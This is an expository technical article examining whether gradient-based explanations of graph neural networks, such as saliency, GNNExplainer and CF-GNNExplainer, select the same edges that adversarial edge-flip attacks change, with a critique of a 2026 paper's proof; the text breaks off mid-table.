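# Do gradient-based explanations of graph neural networks pick the same edges that adversarial attacks change?

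## Edge gradients, explanations and attacks on node predictions

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that works on a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. It computes an output for each node from the features of that node and its neighbours. Researchers use GNNs, for example, to sort papers by topic using their citations, or to spot fraudulent card payments.

Because a graph neural network's output depends on the graph's edges, two fields study which edges matter. Researchers working on explanation look for the edges behind a prediction so that a person can understand or check it, while those studying adversarial attacks look for a few edges to add or delete to make the prediction wrong. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026) argued in *ATEX-CF* that both searches lead to the edges with the largest gradient influence on the prediction.

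### From a citation network to a margin

The usual test dataset is Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers. Each paper is a node, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words in it, and belongs to one of seven topics. In node classification, the model is given the topics of some papers and predicts the topics of the others. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) gave their model 20 labelled papers per topic, along with the features and citations of every paper. Citations help because papers tend to cite others on the same topic, which is called homophily.

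Papers that report results on Cora do not always use the same graph. Kipf and Welling counted 5,429 edges, while Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, counted 5,278. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, used Cora-ML, a different version with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges.

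The adjacency matrix A stores the edges in a table with a row and a column for every node. The entry A_ij is 1 if nodes i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise. In an undirected graph, each edge appears twice, as A_ij and A_ji. Nearly all entries are 0. Cora's 2,708 nodes form about 3.67 million pairs, with almost 700 unconnected pairs for every edge.

Most of the research discussed here uses Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) with two layers:

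Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â · X · W₀ ) · W₁ )

Here X holds the features of all nodes, and W₀ and W₁ are the weights that the model learns in training. The matrix Â is a modified adjacency matrix. To build it, one first adds an edge from every node to itself, a self-loop, so that a node's own features count along with its neighbours'. Then one divides by node degree. Write d_i for the number of neighbours of node i plus one for the self-loop. The entry for two different nodes becomes

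Â_ij = A_ij / √(d_i · d_j)

and the entry for a node with itself becomes 1/d_i. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's numbers with a weighted mixture of its own and its neighbours'. Popular neighbours count for less. If the target has three neighbours (d = 4), a neighbour with eight edges (d = 9) gets a weight of 1/6, or about 0.17, while a neighbour with no other edges (d = 2) gets about 0.35.

The formula mixes features between neighboring papers twice, so a paper's prediction depends only on the features of papers within two edges of it.

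The function between the two mixing steps is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink, so it is called piecewise linear. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes a whole ReLU network similarly, as a continuous function whose input space splits into finitely many pieces, with a single linear formula (plus a constant) on each. The slope predicts the effect of a change exactly within one piece, but may not once the change crosses a kink. *Lower and Upper Bounds for Numbers of Linear Regions* (2022) applies the same idea to GCNs, but treats the node features as the input and holds the graph fixed. Adjacency entries enter the formula differently, because they appear in both mixing steps and again under the square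 roots.

Before the softmax, the model has one score per class for each node, its logits. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities without changing their order. For a target node v, the node whose prediction is under study, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes:

m_v = z_correct − max z_other

The margin is positive when the model classifies the node correctly and negative when it misclassifies it. Zügner and colleagues computed the margin from probabilities instead of logits, which changes its size but not its sign. The margin concerns the true class, whereas an explanation concerns the class the model predicts. These are the same class only when the prediction is correct, so they differ after a successful attack.

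### A gradient for every possible edge

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as an input changes by a tiny amount, but an edge is either present or absent. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, point out that gradients are, strictly speaking, undefined on such data. They therefore let each adjacency entry take any value, such as 0.03, instead of only 0 or 1. The GCN formula also works for these values, so one can differentiate it.

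The edge gradient g_e is the derivative of the margin with respect to the adjacency entry of edge e, taken at the entry's current value. It exists even for pairs of nodes that don't share an edge, because the margin can be differentiated when the entry is 0 as well as when it is 1. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, computed a gradient of this kind for every pair of nodes. They averaged the derivatives for A_ij and A_ji because the two entries must stay equal in an undirected graph. Summing the derivatives instead would double each value without changing the ranking.

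To flip an edge is to add it if it is absent or delete it if it is present. Adding moves the entry by +1 and deleting moves it by −1, and the expression 1 − 2A_e gives the right sign in both cases. Multiplying the slope by the size of the move gives an estimate of what the flip does to the margin:

change in m_v ≈ g_e · (1 − 2A_e)

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) gives the same estimate for a model's loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Attack papers often use the loss, so their signs are the opposite of those used here.

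A present edge with a positive gradient supports the correct class, so it is a candidate for deletion. Adding an absent edge with a negative gradient would shift the prediction towards another class, so that edge is a candidate for addition. In the other two cases, the flip would raise the margin, so an attacker leaves the node pair unchanged.

A made-up example shows all four cases. Suppose a target paper's margin is the sum of 0.5 from its own words and a fixed contribution from each paper it shares an edge with. It has edges to papers P, Q and R, which contribute 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, and none to S or T. Its margin is 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.8.

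| Paper | Edge now | Edge gradient | Flip | Margin after that flip alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | present | +1.2 | delete | 0.6 |
| Q | present | +0.4 | delete | 1.4 |
| R | present | −0.3 | delete | 2.1 |
| S | absent | −1.5 | add | 0.3 |
| T | absent | +0.9 | add | 2.7 |

Adding S does the most damage, and deleting P does the second most. T has the third-largest gradient by size, but it is useless to an attacker because adding it would make the correct prediction safer. So ranking edges by size alone, |g_e|, mixes edges an attacker wants to change with edges an attacker should avoid changing.

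The estimate is exact here only because the margin is a plain sum. In a GCN, a new edge also raises the degrees of the two nodes it joins, which shrinks the weights on all their other edges. When a target goes from three neighbours to four, the weight on its edge to a neighbour with eight edges falls from 0.17 to 0.15. The effect of flipping one edge therefore depends on which other edges are present.

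### Explanations and attacks

Explanations of GNN predictions come in two main kinds. A factual explanation is a small set of existing edges said to support the current prediction. Villia and colleagues define it as a part of the graph on which the model still gives the target the same label. Someone usually has to choose the number of edges in advance. If the explanation can contain only one edge, the natural choice in the example above is P.

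A counterfactual explanation is a smallest set of edge flips that changes the prediction. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) describes finding one as a search for the graph closest to the original that gives a different prediction. Early methods, such as *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021), could only delete edges. Villia and colleagues describe the newer methods that also add them. Deleting edges alone cannot change some predictions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Alice, a loan applicant whom a model rejects because she has three connections and approval requires more than three, so removing connections cannot get her the loan.

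The made-up paper is in the same position. Deleting P and Q leaves a margin of 0.2, and deleting R as well only increases it. If additions are allowed, two flips are enough to change the prediction, either adding S and deleting P (margin −0.9) or adding S and deleting Q (margin −0.1). Both pairs are smallest sets, so both are valid counterfactual explanations. An attacker who wants the lowest margin would pick the pair with P, while an explainer could return either pair. So the attack and the explanation need not match exactly, even in a toy example with five edges.

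An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model's weights are fixed. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the attacker has to anticipate how the weights will respond. Zügner and colleagues consider evasion less realistic for node classification, because models like Kipf and Welling's are trained on a graph that already includes the test nodes and their edges. Evasion is still the right comparison for explanations, because an explanation describes a trained model, and the edge gradient is also computed with the weights fixed.

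The budget is the largest number of flips that an attack or a counterfactual explanation may use. Zügner and colleagues set each target's budget to its number of neighbours plus two, and Zhang and colleagues allowed five flips when they compared attacks with explanations. Even with only five flips, there are roughly 5 × 10³⁰ ways to choose the pairs of nodes in Cora. That is too many to try, so a quick score such as the edge gradient is attractive.

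Counterfactual explanations and evasion attacks both change a prediction with a few flips. Lucic and colleagues say they differ in intent, which is either to explain the model or to fool it. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argued that they also differ formally, in how each relates to the true label and in how strictly each must stay close to the original input. The true label matters most when the model is already wrong, because flips that correct a mistaken prediction can be a good counterfactual explanation but are not an attack. In work that is not specific to graphs, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent. Some resemblance is therefore to be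 expected, but how much there is for particular edges in particular GNNs is an empirical question.

### Three versions of the question

For a target node that the model classifies correctly, an evasion attack flips some edges and an explanation method ranks some edges highest. The question is what share of the edges the two sets have in common, and whether that share is larger than expected by chance.

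That still leaves open which edges the method ranks, and on which graph. A factual explanation of the original graph contains only existing edges, so it can never contain an edge that the attacker adds. Its overlap with a purely additive attack is zero by definition, and that zero reveals nothing about gradients. The question has to be split into three:

1. Does the attacker delete the edges that a pre-attack explanation, computed on the original graph, ranks highest?
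2. Does the attacker add the edges that come top in a pre-attack ranking of absent edges?
3. After the attacker has added edges, does a post-attack explanation, computed on the changed graph, rank those edges highly?

In the made-up example, the gradient-based explanation and the attack pick the same edge each time. P is the best edge to delete and also the existing edge that most supports the prediction. S is the best edge to add and has the most negative gradient of the absent edges. After the attacker adds S and deletes P, S is the edge that most supports the new, wrong prediction. But the example makes this agreement easy, because each edge's contribution doesn't depend on the other edges.

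In a real GCN the answers can differ, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. The post-attack version concerns a different graph and usually a different predicted class. Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis concerned added edges and pre-attack counterfactual explanations, but they measured post-attack factual explanations as a proxy because, they said, the leading counterfactual explainers generally could not add edges.

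The overlap expected by chance also differs greatly between the versions. If a target has four edges and the attacker deletes two of them, an explanation that picks two of the four at random will share one with the attacker on average. If the attacker instead adds five edges to a Cora paper, choosing among about 2,700 possible partners, five random guesses will share an average of about 0.01 edges with the attack. An overlap of one edge is therefore much stronger evidence of agreement when the attacker adds edges than when it deletes them.

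If post-attack explanations pick out added edges, an investigator could run an explainer on a suspicious prediction and check a handful of edges for tampering. Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021) proposed this kind of inspection in *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, then built an attack designed to evade it. If pre-attack explanations pick out the edges worth flipping, a bank that explains its decisions to customers may also be revealing how to change those decisions. And if explainers and attacks rely on the same gradient, both fail where it misjudges the effect of a flip. An explanation could then miss a dangerous edge for the same reason a gradient-based attack did, while an attacker who tests flips directly could still find it.

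## The argument that both select the same edges

Hypothesis 1 in *ATEX-CF* combines two ideas that other researchers had developed separately. Some had compared counterfactual explanations with adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly to fool a model) for data other than graphs. Others had used gradients to choose which edges of a graph to attack.

### Forerunners

Freiesleben noted that a method for fooling image classifiers can also generate counterfactual explanations, but argued that adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations still differ. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, called the two formally equivalent and looked for the difference in what a change means. Pawelczyk and colleagues derived upper bounds on how far apart the outputs of the two kinds of method can be. These results don't carry over directly to graphs. Zhang and colleagues point out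 that Freiesleben's analysis assumes independent input features, whereas in a GNN the effect of one changed edge spreads to other nodes.

Attackers were already ranking edges by gradient in 2018. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, computed an edge gradient for every pair of nodes, using the model's loss L instead of the margin. Their attack, GradArgmax, looks for the m flips with the largest total gradient size:

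maximise Σ |∂L/∂A_e| over m flips

The attack picks edges to flip greedily, one at a time, adding an edge where the gradient of the loss is positive and deleting one where the gradient is negative.

Dai and colleagues tested the attack on GCNs by letting it delete one edge within two steps of each target. They also tried every permitted deletion, which gives the best result any method could reach under that rule. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent. Finance is a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and payment cards, and the other three are citation networks.

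| Dataset | No attack | Random deletion | GradArgmax | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.6 | 67.6 | 63.0 | 62.5 |
| Cora | 81.0 | 78.5 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| Pubmed | 79.9 | 79.0 | 72.4 | 71.8 |
| Finance | 88.7 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 85.2 |

GradArgmax did more than nine-tenths as much damage as exhaustive search on the citation networks, and about two-thirds as much on Finance. So gradients are good at finding a damaging deletion. This supports Hypothesis 1 only indirectly, because the hypothesis is about added edges, which an attacker must choose from thousands of candidates instead of one small neighbourhood.

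GradArgmax did much worse on a different task, counting the connected components of a whole graph. On the smallest graphs it cut one model's accuracy from 93% to 69%, while a genetic algorithm that didn't use gradients cut it to 40%. Dai and colleagues suspected that this was because the model's last step pools all the nodes, which leaves most edges with similar gradients.

### Hypothesis 1 and its proof

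Zhang and colleagues state the hypothesis twice. The version in the main text is that the edges added by a successful evasion attack have "a high graph similarity" to the counterfactual explanation of the original graph. The version in the appendix, next to the proof, is

Sim( ΔG(E⁺), CFEx(G) ) ≈ c, with 0 ≪ c < 1

Here ΔG(E⁺) is the set of edges that the attack adds, and CFEx(G) is the pre-attack counterfactual explanation. Sim is any of three similarity measures. One counts the edits needed to turn one graph into the other, another finds the largest part the two graphs share, and the third compares the embeddings (lists of numbers) that a neural network computes for the two graphs.

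The proof goes as follows:

1. A two-layer GCN with ReLU is piecewise linear, so the margin changes almost linearly when an edge's adjacency entry changes slightly.
2. Adding an absent edge moves its entry from 0 to 1, so the margin changes by about g_e.
3. If two absent edges both have negative gradients, adding the one with the larger |g_e| lowers the margin more.
4. A PGD attack follows the gradient, so it adds the edge with the most negative gradient first. Repeating the argument, an attack with k flips takes the k edges with the largest harmful gradients.
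5. A counterfactual explanation method ranks the same edges highest, so the attack matches the explanation.

Each step is reasonable as a rule of thumb but falls short of a proof. Zhang and colleagues first write that adding an edge changes the margin by "approximately" g_e, and in the next sentence that the change is "on the order of" g_e. An order-of-magnitude estimate is not precise enough to rank edges. Suppose two absent edges have gradients of −1.0 and −0.8, and each estimate may be wrong by 0.2. The real drops could then be 0.8 and 1.0, which reverses the ranking. The order of two edges is guaranteed only if the gap between their gradients is larger than the two errors combined.

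### Three premises and a circle

The argument depends on three premises:

1. Explainers rank edges by the size of the edge gradient.
2. The larger an edge's gradient, the more its flip lowers the margin.
3. An attack with a budget of k flips chooses the k edges with the largest gradients.

Zhang and colleagues argue for the premise about single flips and, more briefly, for the one about attacks, but they assert the premise about explainers without argument. Their appendix defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of flips that changes the prediction and contains no smaller set that also does. In their proof, however, they use the set of edges with the largest |g_e| as the explanation, and this can be a different set. In the made-up example, S has the largest gradient, but adding S alone leaves the margin at 0.3, so S is not a counterfactual explanation.

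If we define both the explanation and the attack's choice as the k edges with the largest |g_e|, the two agree by definition. The premise about single flips then makes no difference, because the lists would match even if the gradients were useless as predictions.

That premise matters because Hypothesis 1 is about successful attacks. Gradient rankings identify the edges those attacks change only if edges with large gradients are damaging to flip. An overlap is therefore informative when at least one of the two methods, the explanation or the attack, selects edges without relying on gradients, for instance by testing flips directly.

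GOttack, the attack in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, chooses new neighbours for the target by their role in the surrounding network, such as the centre of a star, instead of following each edge's gradient. This makes the experiment a more independent test than the proof, but the proof is about a different attack, PGD.

### Large gradients with the wrong sign

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking edges by |g_e| is equivalent to ranking them by "adversarial effectiveness". As written, this is false, because in the made-up example T ranks third by |g_e|, but adding it after the two best flips would raise the margin from −0.9 back to zero and undo the attack.

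Edges like T should be common on Cora. A topic has almost 400 papers on average, and adding an edge from the target to a paper on the same topic will often make the correct prediction safer.

The mistake is easy to repair by ranking edges by the predicted drop in the margin and ignoring any edge whose flip would raise it. The body of the proof already mostly considers only harmful signs. Earlier attacks did the equivalent. Chen and colleagues skipped a pair of nodes if the gradient's sign meant adding an edge that was already there or deleting one that wasn't. *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack* (2018), which applied gradients to predicting missing links, labels such pairs "not attackable". But the explainer needs the same repair, since an explanation that ranks absent edges by gradient size alone will still include T.

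### More than one minimal explanation

An attack can match "the" counterfactual explanation only if there is just one. Zhang and colleagues try to guarantee this by assuming submodularity, the mathematical term for diminishing returns. Let D(S) be the total drop in the margin after making all the flips in a set S. D is submodular if

D(A ∪ {e}) − D(A) ≥ D(B ∪ {e}) − D(B)

whenever B contains all the flips in A and e is a flip outside B. In words, a flip does at least as much damage after a few other flips as it does after those and more.

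Diminishing returns do not make the minimal set unique. Suppose the margin is 1.5 and three absent edges each lower it by 1, regardless of what else the attacker adds. This satisfies the definition, with both sides equal to 1. Adding one edge leaves a margin of 0.5 and adding two leaves −0.5, so any two of the three edges change the prediction, which gives three minimal sets. The same is true when returns strictly diminish. If the first addition lowers the margin by 1, the second by 0.9 and the third by 0.8, any two edges are still enough.

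With a fourth edge of the same kind, there are six minimal sets, so an attacker could add two of the edges while an explainer reports the other two. The overlap would then be zero, even if each gradient exactly predicted the effect of flipping its edge.

Zhang and colleagues allow for several minimal sets and add a tie-breaking rule that selects, for example, the lexicographically smallest one, which is the set that comes first when the edges are sorted by node number. But node numbers have nothing to do with how the model works. Suppose the margin is 1.5 again, and edges to papers 1, 2 and 3 would lower it by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Any two suffice. The rule selects the edges to papers 1 and 2, while a gradient attack adds those to papers 2 and 3. Renumbering the papers can change the explanation but not the attack. One could instead break ties in favour of the largest gradients, but then the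 agreement would again follow from the definition.

It is also doubtful that edge flips in a GNN have diminishing effects. To support the claim that they do, Zhang and colleagues cite one paper on spreading influence through social networks and another on where to place sensors. The sensor paper, *Near-Optimal Observation Selection Using Submodular Functions* by Krause and Guestrin (2007), describes how an extra sensor helps a small deployment more than a large one. This illustrates diminishing effects well, but it isn't evidence about GNNs.

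Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) have a closer result in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*. Their attacker changes the features of selected nodes in a GCN's input graph and leaves the edges unchanged. They proved that the expected number of misclassified nodes across the graph is submodular, so it shows diminishing returns as the attacker selects more nodes. The proof assumes that all ReLUs switch on independently with the same probability, and it treats each node's resistance to the attack as random. The result doesn't guarantee diminishing returns for edge flips around one target in one trained model.

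Edge flips can have increasing returns. Suppose two papers u and w are each more than two edges away from the target v. In a two-layer GCN, joining u to w has no effect on v. But if the attacker has already joined v to u, joining u to w puts w two edges from v and can lower the margin. Zhang and colleagues describe the same pattern elsewhere in their appendix, with an example of three edits in which removing one means that the other two "may no longer have any effect".

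### How much overlap the hypothesis predicts

Zhang and colleagues give no value for c in the formula for Hypothesis 1, no way to calculate it, and no chance level to compare it with, so a wide range of results would be compatible with the hypothesis. The proof doesn't determine c either. If the proof worked, the attack and the explanation would be the same set of edges and their similarity would be perfect, but the hypothesis says that c is less than 1.

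The similarity measure also matters. Zhang and colleagues note that embeddings can be close even when the structures differ. An attack and an explanation can therefore score high on embedding similarity without sharing any edges.

The sizes of the two sets also limit the overlap. In tests on Cora with a budget of five flips, the attacks used all five, while the explanation method ATEX-CF needed an average of 1.62 (0.92 additions and 0.70 deletions). For paper 1978, for example, it deleted the edge to paper 1306 and added one to paper 190. If all five of an attacker's flips are additions, the two sets can share at most 0.92 edges on average, less than a fifth of the attack.

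### A narrower claim that holds

A restricted version of the argument is correct. Suppose the attacker may change at most k adjacency entries by at most ε each, raising the entries of absent edges and lowering those of present ones, and at least k of these changes would lower the margin. For small enough ε, the attacker lowers the margin most by choosing the k edges for which the gradient predicts the largest drops per unit change. The total drop is about ε times the sum of those predicted drops. An explainer that uses the same gradient, from the same model and graph, and keeps only edges whose allowed change would lower the margin will pick the same k edges unless there is a tie.

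Something similar is true for whole flips if the margin is a plain sum of separate contributions, as in the made-up example. Zhang and colleagues use an additive model of this kind elsewhere in their appendix, though not in the proof of Hypothesis 1. If an attacker of such a model makes the most damaging flips in order, stops as soon as the prediction changes, and needs k flips, then no k − 1 flips could have changed the prediction, because the k − 1 most damaging ones did not. The attacker has therefore found a smallest set of flips that changes the prediction. This is by definition a counterfactual explanation, though an explainer may return a different one. The same result is not guaranteed for a GCN, because its margin depends on products of adjacency entries and on node degrees, as well as on each edge separately.

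## Which edges explanation methods rank highly

The proof of Hypothesis 1 assumes that explanation methods pick the edges with the largest |g_e|. Among six widely used methods, only saliency, which uses the gradient itself as the score, can rank all pairs of nodes this way. In normal use, the other five give absent edges a score of zero or no score, and even for existing edges, some produce scores that depend little on the gradient's size.

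### Methods that report gradients

Saliency uses the edge gradient as the score. He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, define it as the derivative of the model's output at the target node, f_v, with respect to the edge's weight:

score(e) = ∂f_v / ∂A_e

If f_v is the margin, this is g_e, and sorting by size gives the ranking in Zhang and colleagues' proof. But many people compute saliency on the score of the predicted class, which can give a different order. Suppose one edge adds 1.0 to the correct class's score and 0.9 to the runner-up's, while another adds 0.5 to the correct class's score and nothing to the runner-up's. Saliency on the class score ranks the first edge higher, but saliency on the margin, which an attacker needs to lower, ranks the second higher, by 0.5 to 0.1.

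Saliency software often drops the sign and reports only |g_e|. In the earlier made-up example, the existing edge to paper R has a gradient of −0.3, so it counts against the correct class. If that gradient were −1.3, the edge to R would rank first among existing edges by absolute value, above the edge to P at 1.2, and deleting it would strengthen the correct prediction.

Saliency could rank every pair of nodes in Cora, but researchers seldom use it that way. He and Mishne, for example, define every method they compare as scoring only the edges already in the graph.

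Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the adjacency entry:

score(e) = A_e · g_e

Gradient times input scores an existing edge as g_e, because A_e is 1, so it ranks existing edges as the signed gradient does. It scores every absent edge as 0, because A_e is 0, however large the gradient. The absent edge to paper S has a gradient of −1.5 and is the attacker's best flip, but it gets the same score as an absent edge that has no effect on the prediction.

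Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, averages the gradient over a series of graphs instead of using one. It starts from a baseline graph A′ and moves in a straight line to the real graph A:

score(e) = (A_e − A′_e) · ∫₀¹ g_e(A′ + α(A − A′)) dα

The scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. In the made-up example, the baseline is an empty graph, and P, Q and R get scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3. These add up to 1.3, which is the margin with all three edges (1.8) minus the margin with none (0.5).

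An empty baseline again gives every absent edge a score of zero, because A_e and A′_e are both 0. If A′ instead contains the edge to S, the first factor is −1 and the edge scores +1.5, which means that its absence supports the correct prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that such scores have meaning only relative to choices like the baseline, and that researchers should report these choices.

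Integrated gradients can also rank existing edges differently from the plain gradient. Suppose neighbours B and C supply the same evidence, so that together they add min(1, A_B + A_C) to the margin, and neighbour D adds 0.3 · A_D. With all three edges present, the plain gradient is 0.3 for D and 0 for B and C, because either B or C is enough without the other. Integrated gradients from an empty graph gives B and C 0.5 each and D 0.3. An attacker who can delete only one edge should choose D, which the plain gradient ranks first. An attacker who can delete two should choose B and C, because deleting both lowers the margin by 1.0, even though the plain gradient at the original graph ranks them last.

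He and Mishne note that gradient times input and integrated gradients are equivalent for a one-layer linear network that adds up the features of each node's neighbours. Both methods also match occlusion, which deletes each edge in turn and measures the change in the output. Kipf and Welling's GCN has a second layer, ReLUs and degree-based weights, so these equivalences aren't guaranteed for it.

### Methods that learn a mask

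Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, considered gradients unsuitable for explaining graphs. They pointed out that gradients on discrete inputs such as adjacency matrices can be "very large but only on very small intervals". Their method, GNNExplainer, instead gives each existing edge a weight between 0 and 1 and runs the trained model on the weighted graph. It then adjusts the weights to make the original prediction as likely as possible. Leaving out some extra terms, it minimises

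−log P(ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M), X)

Here ŷ is the predicted class and M is the mask, a table of adjustable numbers. The function σ turns each number in M into a weight between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The extra terms favour small explanations and push the weights towards 0 or 1. The edges with the highest weights form the explanation. Edges absent from the graph can't be among them, because their entries are zero and stay zero when multiplied by any weight.

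GNNExplainer adjusts its edge weights by gradient descent, but the resulting weights depend mostly on the gradients' signs. He and Mishne proved this for a simplified binary classifier, looking at one edge at a time. The best weight is 1 if an edge's gradient stays positive as its weight goes from 0 to 1, and 0 if the gradient stays negative. In the made-up example, P and Q would both get a weight of 1, although P contributes three times as much, so an explanation limited to one edge could contain either. The penalty on explanation size makes the weights depend partly on the gradient's magnitude, because an edge keeps its weight only if it helps by more than the penalty. This separates useful edges from nearly useless ones but doesn't rank the useful ones.

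To test this in practice, He and Mishne compared GNNExplainer's weights with a crude substitute that gives 1 to every edge with a positive gradient and 0 to the rest. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional. The similarity averaged 0.998 for a one-layer model that predicts whether a node has more red or blue neighbours, and 0.85 for a four-layer model that predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node. It was 0.957 for a two-layer GCN on one Cora paper.

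These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because cosine similarity is high for any two masks that keep most of the edges. If 80% of the edges had positive gradients, a mask that kept every edge would score 0.89 against the substitute. A better reason to accept the result for node classification is that its main condition usually holds there. When He and Mishne lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in small steps, only a small percentage of the gradients changed sign. In graph classification, where the model labels a whole graph, almost all of the gradients changed sign.

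This is a difficulty for Hypothesis 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof is about gradient size, but they tested the hypothesis with GNNExplainer, which responds mainly to gradient sign.

PGExplainer scores edges with a second neural network. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, train this network on many predictions at once, so that it can explain new ones without starting again. For an edge between nodes i and j and a target v, the score is

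ω_ij = MLP([z_i ; z_j ; z_v])

where the z's are the embeddings that the GNN has computed for the three nodes, and MLP is a small neural network. During training, PGExplainer draws random subgraphs in which high-scoring edges are more likely to appear, and adjusts the MLP until the GNN's output on these subgraphs resembles its original output. A high score therefore means that an edge helps to reproduce the prediction. As with GNNExplainer, an edge that counts against the prediction simply gets a low score, much like an irrelevant one.

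PGExplainer's formula could score any pair of nodes, but the training subgraphs contain only existing edges, so a score for an absent edge would be a guess. Even for existing edges, PGExplainer's ranking need not match the gradient ranking, because gradients help train the MLP but the finished score doesn't include g_e.

CF-GNNExplainer looks for deletions that change the prediction. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes its mask as a perturbation matrix that acts on the adjacency matrix to remove edges:

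A_new = P ⊙ A

The method starts with P close to 1 for every edge. It lowers entries of P by gradient descent to make the current prediction less likely, with a penalty for each deletion. It then rounds P to decide which edges to delete, and returns the smallest set of deletions it finds that changes the prediction. On three benchmark datasets, Lucic and colleagues found that it removed fewer than three edges on average, and that at least 94% of the removed edges were known to be important.

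Of the three mask methods, this method is the closest to a gradient attack. By the chain rule, the derivative of the margin with respect to P_e is A_e · g_e, which is gradient times input. If all the entries of P start equal and the loss follows the margin, the first step lowers the entries of the most supportive edges the most. The method therefore uses both the sign and the size of the gradient, but only for existing edges. Later steps recompute the gradients on a partly deleted graph, so the final choice is guaranteed to match the original ranking only if the gradients don't change, as when the margin is a plain sum.

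The table shows the scores from four of the methods in the made-up example. The GNNExplainer scores are the best possible weights without the size penalty, assuming there are only two classes.

| Method | P (present) | Q (present) | R (present) | S (absent) | T (absent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency on the margin | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| Gradient times input | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
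| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer | 1 | 1 | 0 | none | none |

CF-GNNExplainer would find no explanation here, because no set of deletions changes the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues' own explainer, ATEX-CF, does use |g_e|, but for pruning. Once it has a set of flips that changes the prediction, it tries to undo them one by one, starting with the smallest |g_e|. It keeps a flip only if undoing it would change the prediction back.

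### A ceiling on the overlap

Suppose an attack makes k flips and d of them are deletions. A pre-attack explanation made of existing edges can include the deleted edges but none of the added ones, so

(flips that are also in the explanation) / k ≤ d / k

This limit applies however good the explainer is. Even an "explanation" that listed every edge in the graph could not exceed it.

The limit is low because attackers mostly add edges. Zhang and colleagues ran two attacks, GOttack and Nettack, with five flips each. Zügner and colleagues introduced Nettack. The table gives the average number of edges added and deleted for the targets whose prediction changed. Loan-Decision is a social network of loan applicants, and ogbn-arxiv is a large citation network of computer science papers.

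| Dataset | Attack | Additions | Deletions | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Nettack | 3.86 | 1.14 | 23% |
| Cora | GOttack | 4.70 | 0.30 | 6% |
| Loan-Decision | Nettack | 3.01 | 1.99 | 40% |
| Loan-Decision | GOttack | 4.25 | 0.75 | 15% |
| ogbn-arxiv | Nettack | 4.38 | 0.62 | 12% |
| ogbn-arxiv | GOttack | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

For many individual targets, the attack and the explanation cannot have any edges in common. If GOttack deletes an average of 0.30 edges on Cora, at least 70% of its successful attacks must delete none, so the edges they change cannot appear in an explanation made of existing edges.

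Explainers that can add edges as well as delete them still give small explanations, which limits their overlap with an attack. C2Explainer, a newer example, averaged 0.58 additions and 1.37 deletions on Cora. If those averages hold for GOttack's targets, C2Explainer's explanations could include at most about 18% of the edges GOttack changes.

A low overall overlap therefore doesn't show that explainers and attackers disagree about which existing edges matter. Dividing the number of shared edges by the number of deletions, instead of the number of flips, would test that. But with only about four edges per Cora paper, much of that overlap could be due to chance.

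### Small changes that alter the explanation

Comparing an attack with an explanation also assumes that the explanation is reasonably stable. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this by looking for edge flips that change the explanation while the prediction stays correct. Their attacker knows which edges the explainer originally chose and what loss it minimises, but not the internal details of its training. The attacker may not delete any of the chosen edges, since that would change the explanation trivially, and must keep the distribution of node degrees almost the same.

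The stronger of the two attacks estimates how the explainer's weights would change during training, then searches for edge flips that would give low weights to the edges the explainer originally chose. It tries every split of the budget between additions and deletions, discards graphs that break the rules, and keeps the graph whose explanation changes most.

Li and colleagues measured the percentage of the original explanatory edges that dropped out of the explanation. The table gives their results for a GCN on three real datasets. OGBN-Products is a network of Amazon products that people buy together, and the attacker could make ten flips on it. MUTAG consists of molecules and Reddit-Binary of discussion threads, and the attacker could make two flips on each.

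| Explainer | Flips | OGBN-Products | MUTAG | Reddit-Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | random | 21.1 | 34.6 | 33.3 |
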